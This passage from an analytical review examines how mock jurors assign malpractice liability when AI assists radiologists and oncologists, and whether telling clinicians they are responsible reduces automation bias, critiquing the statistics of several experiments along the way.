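An investigator who asked Thompson's questions might need months to work out what everyone contributed to a missed bleed, but jurors usually decide only whether one or two defendants were negligent. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that researchers can't easily study how real jurors react to AI, because most malpractice claims settle in private and the rest take years. Instead, researchers ask people to judge short hypothetical cases, called vignettes. They randomly assign people to read versions that differ in some detail, so a large difference between the groups' answers is unlikely to have another cause.

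### A missed finding with and without AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a vignette experiment on radiologist liability in *NEJM AI* in 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that they recruited 1,334 English-speaking adults living in the United States. Of the participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, delaying treatment and leading to the patient's death.

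One version of each case didn't mention AI. In the other four, software had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or didn't learn how often the software was wrong. Everyone then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the patient's family. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who did so:

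| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The software also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The software also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The software found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The software found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, the share siding with the plaintiff was higher than without AI, by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and about 14 in the cancer case. Bernstein, who was surprised by the size of the increase, calls it an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

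Some penalty is reasonable, because a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again, but overruling a correct one doesn't prove carelessness.

Jurors also know the outcome when they judge a radiologist. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois, as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, it is hard to convince jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. This problem predates AI, but a correct AI flag probably makes it worse, because the patient's lawyer can say that the software flagged the abnormality in time.

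The versions where the software also missed the abnormality are closer to the altered CT case, where philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible. Half of the participants in the bleed case still thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. Participants had to decide for themselves whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, so their answers don't show that they would blame someone who couldn't have seen it. But the software's failure by itself gave the radiologist little protection, as the share siding with the plaintiff was only about six percentage points lower than without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

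### What an error rate tells a juror

The experiment includes both a false omission rate, which is the share of the software's "normal" results that are wrong, and a false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are wrong. Its false discovery rate of 50% falls between those of the two hospitals in the earlier example.

Learning these rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. The share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when the software had found the bleed, and from 50% to 34% when it had missed it. The drops in the cancer case were much smaller, about six and seven points, and could easily have arisen by chance with roughly 136 people in each group. Bernstein's team suggested that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

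Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates corrects this assumption. His team also suggested that reminding jurors of random errors in software might make them more forgiving of a radiologist's errors. But jurors might instead have inferred from the 1% rate that the bleed was hard to see, because software that rarely misses a bleed missed this one. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling some participants that 10% of the software's "normal" results are wrong. This higher rate should help the radiologist at least as much as the 1% rate if people simply need reminding that software makes mistakes, but less if they are judging how hard the bleed was to see.

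The sympathy these numbers create may be undeserved. If only one scan in 100 contains a bleed, software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1%. Jurors would also need to know how common bleeds are among the hospital's patients.

A false discovery rate of 50% can mislead jurors in the other direction by making the flag sound worthless, even though half of the flagged patients have a bleed. Under the earlier example's assumptions about the radiologist, about one in ten overruled flags would be correct. That is a good reason to ask for a second opinion before anyone gives t-PA, so a juror could fairly treat the 50% figure as evidence against a radiologist who didn't ask.

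### One reading or two

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. They posted the experiment as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read a version of the original CT vignette. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without AI, then read it again after seeing the flag.

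*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist did a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. Penn State's announcement describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the plaintiff, but the increase is about 41%. The single-reading result is close to the 72.9% from the earlier experiment, which makes the penalty for overruling a correct flag more believable. The two-reading result is close to the 56.3% from the earlier group that read about no AI, though this comparison is looser because it involves different people in a different experiment.

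AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a radiologist who missed a bleed on two readings looked better than one who missed it on a single reading because jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first reason is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the case, because the radiologist overruled the software. Participants may instead have suspected that the radiologist who read the scan once had dismissed the flag without much thought.

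The experiment can't show whether the number of readings or their order made the difference, because the radiologist in the second version both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. The preprint leaves both explanations open by concluding that the penalty falls when radiologists read the images twice, "or at least" when they give an interpretation before using AI. Separating the two would require a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the flag.

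The answer would affect how much work a hospital has to do. If jurors care about an independent first reading, radiologists have to read every scan before they know which ones the software will flag, which may also be a useful safeguard for patients. If jurors care only about a second look, radiologists could reread only the flagged scans on which they are about to overrule the software. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the software misses the abnormality too.

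### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

A doctor choosing a drug dose often has to act on a prediction that nobody can check directly, whereas a radiologist can look for a bleed. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from AI would increase their risk of liability, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using answers collected in March 2020 from 1,356 people in a sample chosen to represent American adults.

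Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts whom they appoint themselves, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable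 decision:

| The AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all four groups, participants gave the worst ratings to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, which departed from both normal practice and the software's recommendation. When the software recommended five times the normal dose, the 2020 participants rated following the advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it and giving the normal dose. Later participants rated the two decisions about equally. Neither experiment supports the prediction that rejecting unusual advice would protect the doctor.

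Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it shrank from 1.90 points in the 2020 study to 0.71 in theirs. The two teams recruited participants through different companies, so it isn't clear whether public attitudes changed. A lawyer who relied on the 2020 figures would probably overestimate how much jurors care about following the software's advice.

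German physicians were more lenient overall and rated a doctor who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and may know less about the relevant specialty or about court work than court-appointed experts.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the software was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor accepted its recommendation, and right whenever the doctor rejected it. This means participants preferred a doctor who had followed bad advice to one who had ignored good advice. No version described a doctor who rejected bad advice, since that patient would presumably not have been harmed and would have had no reason to sue. If jurors hear only about AI flags that a radiologist was wrong to overrule, they may underestimate how often overruling a flag is sensible.

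The ratings don't translate easily into verdicts. Almost all the averages are above the middle of the scale, so participants generally found the doctor's decision fairly reasonable. In Bernstein's versions without error rates, however, participants mostly sided with the plaintiff or split evenly. The experiments used different cases and questions. They are better evidence of what makes a doctor look worse than of how likely a doctor is to lose in court.

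### The demand that physicians know when to trust AI

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI places an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that AI is being adopted faster than lawmakers can regulate it by health organisations, which expect physicians to reduce errors by using it. Physicians must also decide when to overrule it, often without knowing how it reached its recommendation, and can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. If the patient is harmed, people tend to consider the physician more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this situation "no-win", and Patil and colleagues fear that the pressure will lead to burnout and more errors.

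This is close to Smith and colleagues' dilemma, in which the clinician is at fault whenever the decision turns out badly. The experiments support only the half about ignoring good advice, which clearly made the doctor look worse. Following bad advice didn't have the same effect. When the software and the radiologist both missed the abnormality, participants judged the radiologist no more harshly than when there was no AI, and Tobia's participants preferred the doctor who accepted the advice. A physician who wanted only to avoid liability would therefore usually do better to agree with the software.

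Radiologists who agree with the software can still be blamed. Half of the participants in the bleed case, and nearly two-thirds in the cancer case, sided with the plaintiff even though the software had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein's experiments didn't test cases in which the radiologist accepts a false flag. In such a case, a stroke patient without a bleed might go without t-PA and suffer lasting damage. If jurors blamed the radiologist for that as well, Patil and colleagues would be right about both kinds of error.

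One-sided pressure could still harm patients. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The same incentive would affect the radiologist who suspected a tumour when a more accurate system classified it as benign. Deferring might be right on the evidence, but fear of a lawsuit is a bad reason to defer, because the fear would be just as strong if the system were less accurate than the radiologist.

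Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take on more of the burden. A hospital could give physicians checklists for evaluating the software's output, record what happened to patients, and tell staff where the software had worked well or badly. Physicians could practise on simulated cases, where a mistake harms nobody. Patil and colleagues also call for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI contributes to a bad outcome.

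Bernstein's results suggest another reason for a hospital to keep such records, since the error rates might help a radiologist in court. But if only one flag in twenty were false, telling jurors so would presumably make a radiologist who overruled a flag look much worse. A hospital that collects error rates mainly to defend its staff might be tempted to stop when the software improves, just when radiologists most need to know that they should give its flags more weight.

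### Blaming a person or a machine teammate

Someone who works closely with AI may also get more of the blame than someone who works with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, which reports four non-medical studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but did not indicate that either member had caused it.

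Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined themselves as the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The employee's average share was higher with an AI teammate every time:

| The team's mistake | Who the employee was | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
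| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford (study 3) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In the first study, people who imagined working with the AI system still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility. The effect was about as large for wrong file numbers, which only caused extra work for another team, as for falsified information, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't seem to explain it.

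Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI system as having less autonomy because it works within limits that others set. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share rose. This is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility and may have chosen ratings to justify their earlier answers.

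How much of a mind people saw in the teammate made no clear difference to how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues distinguish being able to think from being free to choose, and someone could believe that an AI system is clever while holding the people who gave it its task responsible. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, by contrast, links seeing a mind in an AI system with blaming it more. The paper opens with a case at Stanford Medical Center, where an early distribution of Covid vaccines included only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians and the leadership blamed "very complex algorithms".

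Participants in the bank studies couldn't express that view, because they could only divide responsibility between the employee and the AI system. They couldn't assign any to the bank that designed the job or the company that built the software. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, which is fair for two people when nothing else is known about them. But if an AI system can't deserve blame, as Verdicchio and Perin argue, its half doesn't automatically belong to the employee. Some of it may belong to others the slider left out, so an employee who gets 65 points might be a small-scale liability sink.

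The effect might be stronger in medicine, since a doctor has professional duties and signs the report. It might also be weaker, because jurors could see the hospital's software as equipment instead of a teammate. Nyilasy and colleagues leave healthcare to future research.

### Giving people someone else to blame

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved in the harm than when a physician had acted alone, and were more likely to say they would complain or take legal action. The difference was smaller when physicians had worked interactively with the AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, Yeun Joon Kim relates the findings to a wider bias against algorithms.

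People may have reasons other than bias for blaming the hospital more. The hospital chose the software and decided how staff would use it, so it has more control over an AI-assisted diagnosis than over a physician's private judgement, and people may be noticing this. They may also think that a hospital has neglected its duty if it lets software act without much involvement from a doctor.

The result also gives hospitals a questionable incentive to show that a physician worked closely with the software, even if the physician had little time and no influence over its settings. This could reduce criticism of the hospital, perhaps by shifting blame to the physician, without making patients any safer. An experiment that asked about both the physician and the hospital in every version of the vignette could show whether blame shifts in this way.

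Evidence about developers is especially scarce. In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have scarcely measured how the public reallocates responsibility as AI becomes more autonomous. In September 2026, before collecting any data, they published a plan for an experiment with about 300 Romanian adults. Each participant will read four scenarios about planning facial surgery. In the first, the software only analyses images, and in the last it produces a plan that the surgeon rarely changes. Dina and colleagues expect responsibility to move from the surgeon to the developer as the software does more.

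Participants will rate the surgeon, the hospital and the developer separately, so they can hold all three highly responsible, as Kiener would in some cases. They will also rate "unavoidable medical uncertainty". A participant who rates this high and everything else low would be describing something like a responsibility gap. Bernstein's participants could decide that the radiologist had met the duty of care, but that answer didn't show whether they blamed the hospital or nobody.

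Making the radiologist the only defendant could also inflate the blame they receive. Some jurors might find against the radiologist because they feel the patient deserves compensation and see no other way to provide it. They might judge the radiologist more leniently if they could find against the developer or the hospital instead. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants a choice of defendants.

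### From an individual answer to a verdict

Real jurors deliberate, which could make the AI penalty larger or smaller. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from a population that answered like Bernstein's participants, a majority would initially favour the patient about 56% of the time with no AI, but about 92% of the time when the software had found the bleed. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the penalty would be about 36 points between juries, compared with 17 points between individuals. But one juror who understood how often such software raises false alarms might persuade the others to excuse the radiologist.

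Expert witnesses could also change the result. Participants in these experiments had to guess what a competent doctor would have done. At a trial, an expert for the radiologist could show jurors the scan and explain how faint the bleed was, and the patient's expert would presumably point out where it was visible. Tobia and colleagues note that each side would also call an expert on whether doctors should follow the software's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but in a real stroke case the lawyers might argue over how much of the brain damage would have happened anyway.

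The judge decides what evidence the jury hears, and could exclude the error rates that helped the radiologist in the bleed case, perhaps because the developer had measured them at other hospitals or on an older version of the software. A judge who admitted them could also explain that a false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the flags are correct, which Bernstein's participants had to work out for themselves.

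Predictions about juries can affect cases that settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely trial outcome influences what the two sides will accept in a settlement. If insurers believe that jurors punish radiologists for overruling the software's correct flags, they may pay more to settle such cases and press hospitals to discourage radiologists from disagreeing with the software, even if real juries would not behave that way.

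## Experiments on clinicians who are told how responsibility is divided

Fear of blame could push radiologists to agree with the software, but it could also lead clinicians to check the software's output more carefully when they know that they alone will answer for a diagnosis. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* by telling physicians different things about who was responsible.

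### Ten cases and four statements

Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians in China through an online platform, which assigned them at random to four groups. Nine failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. One group read that they were solely responsible for the final diagnosis, and another that responsibility was shared equally. A "dynamic" group got a reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed, and a control group read nothing about responsibility.

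All the physicians then worked through ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. Each case had the same steps:

1. The physician gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.
2. The system showed a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, along with its reasons.
3. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case.
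4. If they differed, the physician could change the diagnosis, and then rated their confidence again.

The table gives the results. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true difference could be.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points | Gap between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
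| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the true effect could be a gain or loss of several points. Accuracy dropped in the equal-responsibility group, but not significantly (P = .07). That group's confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did.

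The full-responsibility group did beat the equal-responsibility group by ten points, but the difference was barely significant (P = .047). Liu and Wu made six such comparisons for accuracy and six for confidence, so one result this close to the threshold could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that telling physicians they carry only half of the responsibility does harm. Emphasising their full responsibility had no apparent benefit, because the control group did just as well without hearing about it.

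However, the control group may not have been a neutral comparison. Physicians usually assume that a diagnosis is their responsibility unless someone tells them otherwise. The trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* regarded this responsibility as inseparable from their professional role, with or without AI. If the Chinese physicians thought the same, they already believed the full-responsibility statement before reading it, and the experiment compared two groups that both felt fully responsible.

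### A gap that is too small

The dynamic group's gap of 0.040 between confidence and correctness looks remarkably small. Liu and Wu converted each confidence rating to a scale from 0 to 1, scored each diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and took the absolute difference as the gap. A physician who gave a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.8 would have a gap of 0.8 on that case.

If they calculated the gap case by case and then averaged it, 0.040 is barely possible. The dynamic group got 28.3% of its diagnoses wrong. Suppose that these physicians gave every correct diagnosis the maximum rating of 7, so that those cases added nothing to the gap. Their average confidence in the wrong diagnoses would then have to be

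0.040 / 0.283 ≈ 0.14,

which is less than 2 on the original scale. They would have had to recognise nearly all their wrong answers as wrong and submit them anyway. If they had been less than certain of some correct answers, they would have needed even lower confidence in the wrong ones. A physician who gave every case a 7 and made errors at the group's average rate would have a gap of 0.28.

Liu and Wu may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with the share of cases that physician got right. A physician who got seven of ten cases right with an average confidence of 0.74 would then have a gap of only 0.04, even if they were most confident about the three they got wrong. A small gap therefore shows that a physician is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall, but not that they know which of their diagnoses to doubt.

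They may also have kept the minus signs, so that one physician's underconfidence cancelled out another's overconfidence. The standard deviation in the dynamic group was 0.084, about twice the average. That would be ordinary if the gaps could be negative but strange if they couldn't, because most physicians would need a gap of almost exactly zero while a few had large ones.

If this guess is right, each group's average confidence is its accuracy plus its gap, which gives 0.74 in the control group, 0.79 under full responsibility, 0.88 under equal responsibility and 0.76 in the dynamic group. The dynamic group would then have been about as confident as the control group, and its smaller gap would mostly reflect its higher accuracy rather than a separate effect. The equal-responsibility group would be more interesting, because its members were both more confident and more often wrong than the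 control group.

Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians may have left some of the thinking to the AI because they shared responsibility with it, though they acknowledge they didn't measure this. The statement may also have changed what the physicians thought of the software. Someone told that an AI system has half the responsibility could reasonably infer that it is about as good as a doctor, and feel more confident after agreeing with it.

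It is unclear whom the physicians thought they were sharing responsibility with. The published article describes the statements as dividing accountability between clinicians and the AI's developers, but in Liu and Wu's protocol, the equal-responsibility group shares it with "the AI system". Software can't apologise or pay compensation as a developer can, so a physician who took the protocol's wording literally might have concluded that nobody would answer for the other half.

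### What the reminder changed

The dynamic group's advantage is harder to attribute to chance. The group made 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240 (P = .004), a difference that would narrowly remain significant after correction for all twelve comparisons. But under the protocol, physicians in this group also saw how confident the AI was, and when they disagreed with it, the prompt included instructions to verify the information and to take responsibility for the decision. Any of these could have improved their accuracy.

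A prompt to check again can work without mentioning responsibility. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians who had to decide from pictures of tissue samples whether patients had a fictitious disease. Some learned how often the AI was wrong or right, and others did not. A warning about errors made the students less likely to adopt the AI's bias, although nobody had told them they were responsible for the outcome. The students had no medical training, so this is only indirect evidence about physicians.

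Liu and Wu's other measurements make the responsibility explanation less likely. After the ten cases, the physicians rated how much credit they deserved for the diagnoses, and those in the dynamic and equal-responsibility groups claimed less than those in the other two. Credit isn't the same as responsibility, but if the reminder had worked by making physicians feel that the decision was theirs, they would probably have claimed more credit. The same two groups also reported less mental effort, which is surprising if the reminder made them recheck each disputed case thoroughly.

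The AI's displayed confidence could explain both results. A physician who sees high confidence for one diagnosis and low confidence for another can easily decide when to defer to the AI. This would improve accuracy with little effort if GPT-5.2 displayed lower confidence on the cases it got wrong.

All four groups of physicians had similar accuracy before they saw the AI's advice. The dynamic and equal-responsibility groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the other two, at rates that did not differ significantly from each other, but the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. The dynamic group must have made better choices about when to revise, and seeing the AI's confidence could have helped.

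The equal-responsibility group's low score is still odd. Physicians who copied every answer would have matched GPT-5.2's score, so copying would have improved their accuracy if the model got most of the ten cases right. Liu and Wu don't report how often it was right, so readers can't tell whether deferring to it was sensible in this experiment.

The physicians also knew which statement they had read, and those who got repeated prompts to verify may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They had little time to verify anything. The study's trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors* (2026), gives the session length as about ten minutes, which is less than a minute per case, including the time to read GPT-5.2's reasons.

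The group sizes raise a smaller doubt. Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation, in which each physician has an equal chance of being assigned to any of the four groups, regardless of earlier assignments. After nine exclusions, this would leave exactly 24 people in every group only about one time in a thousand. Perhaps the platform filled a quota for each group instead, which would differ from the procedure in the article but wouldn't necessarily bias the results.

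### Whether the person who decides also checks

Other trials don't mention responsibility but leave the decision to the clinician, as hospitals do with a decision-support tool. They show how often clinicians then follow wrong advice. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

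The physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the average difference across all six cases was 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Training and a free choice about whether to use the tool weren't enough to protect the physicians from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better with no advice.

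Clinicians can follow advice that they don't much trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy on average, but still accepted them half the time (in 374 of 748 decisions). They rejected the correct ones about one time in six. Overall, they made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

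These participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. They therefore had a reason to be careful and plenty of evidence that the AI was unreliable. The sample supports only weak conclusions about physicians, because most participants were nurses and the researchers didn't verify anyone's credentials.

Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern for middle-ear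 infections, where medical students were the most easily misled and doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the least.

Telling clinicians who is responsible gives them no new knowledge. An inexperienced radiologist who sees nothing wrong with a suggestion can't correct it, however responsible they feel for the report. They also may not notice that they need help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence was unrelated to whether the tool was right.

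Clinicians also sometimes rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Iversen (2025), in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases*, reported on a trial of routine breast screening at a Stockholm hospital, with about 55,000 women. Radiologists were less likely to call a woman back for more tests if only the AI had flagged her mammogram. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI across the studies it reviewed, with excessive reliance or related biases in 10 of 57.

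Results from written cases may therefore exaggerate how readily clinicians defer at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives another reason to think so. In that trial, the researchers could hardly tell specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot from notes on patients who hadn't. This is some evidence that the specialists didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes might also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the specialists, so the comparison doesn't show what the specialists would do with a bad assessment.

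If clinicians sometimes trust software too much and sometimes too little, making them more cautious won't always help patients. The radiologist in the original CT case might have overruled the correct flag because they felt entirely responsible for the report.

### Feeling responsible

Holding clinicians responsible can improve their checking only if it changes how they think while they work. Liu and Wu didn't ask their physicians how responsible they felt. The question about credit is a poor substitute, since people may be happy to share credit for a diagnosis but still expect to take the blame.

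Psychologists have studied a related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one's own actions are producing an outcome. They sometimes measure it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between a voluntary action and its effect. People tend to underestimate this time, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, a 2012 experiment with non-clinicians, the estimates grew steadily longer as a machine took over more of the task, and participants' ratings of their own control fell.

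Some of the German trainees suspected that AI recommendations could subtly affect their sense of responsibility, even though they firmly rejected handing responsibility over. If that is common, a hospital can't assume that staff who sign a statement accepting full responsibility will feel responsible during a long shift. But a weaker sense of agency doesn't prove that they check less carefully, since someone could feel detached from a decision and still examine the scan properly out of habit.

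### Being answerable and being careful

The idea of using accountability to reduce automation bias comes from aviation research. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In a later flight simulation, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, whichever group they were in. Perhaps feeling accountable made them check their instruments more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable.

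Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results on whether making people accountable helps. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. In a hiring task that BrainFacts describes in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility didn't help.

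Among radiologists, one kind of accountability may have made things worse. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with results they believed came from AI. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The radiologists believed one time that the AI's results would be deleted, and another time that the results would stay in the patient's file, where anyone could later see that a radiologist had disagreed.

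| | No AI | Wrong AI result, deleted | Wrong AI result, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI called the X-ray normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary follow-up scans when the AI called the X-ray abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The radiologists followed wrong AI results more often when they thought the results would be kept on record, although only the difference for unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on file. The evidence is limited because they analysed only five radiologists. With eight false alarms each, the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two readings out of 40. No real patient or lawsuit depended on the answers, so the effect could be stronger in a hospital, or it could disappear when a careless agreement might injure someone.

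The mock-jury results gave radiologists a similar reason to agree with the software, and agreeing takes less work than examining the scan again. Accountability would encourage checking only if radiologists also expected questions about why they agreed.

These experiments don't show that making clinicians fully responsible makes them more careful. The most direct test, Liu and Wu's comparison of the full-responsibility and control groups, was too small to rule out a useful effect. Given how much their physicians' scores varied, an experiment would need about 160 physicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement. It would also need to give both groups the same reminder to check and tell only one group that they were responsible. A physician can reach the right diagnosis by copying a good model without checking anything, so researchers could plant errors in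 the advice and record how long each physician spent on a case and whether they went back to the patient's details.

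## Surveys and interviews with clinicians and patients

Liu and Wu's control group may have felt fully responsible for their diagnoses even without reading a statement about responsibility. Interviews suggest that many doctors feel this way. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, said that if a patient receives a wrong interpretation, "the error is from the radiologist".

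Someone who makes a remark like this may be describing the current rules, defending them, or predicting whom other people will blame. A doctor could believe that the law makes them responsible, think this unfair, and still intend to follow the software whenever they disagree with it. It therefore helps to ask separately who is responsible now, who should be, and what clinicians would do when they disagree with the software.

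### Who is responsible now

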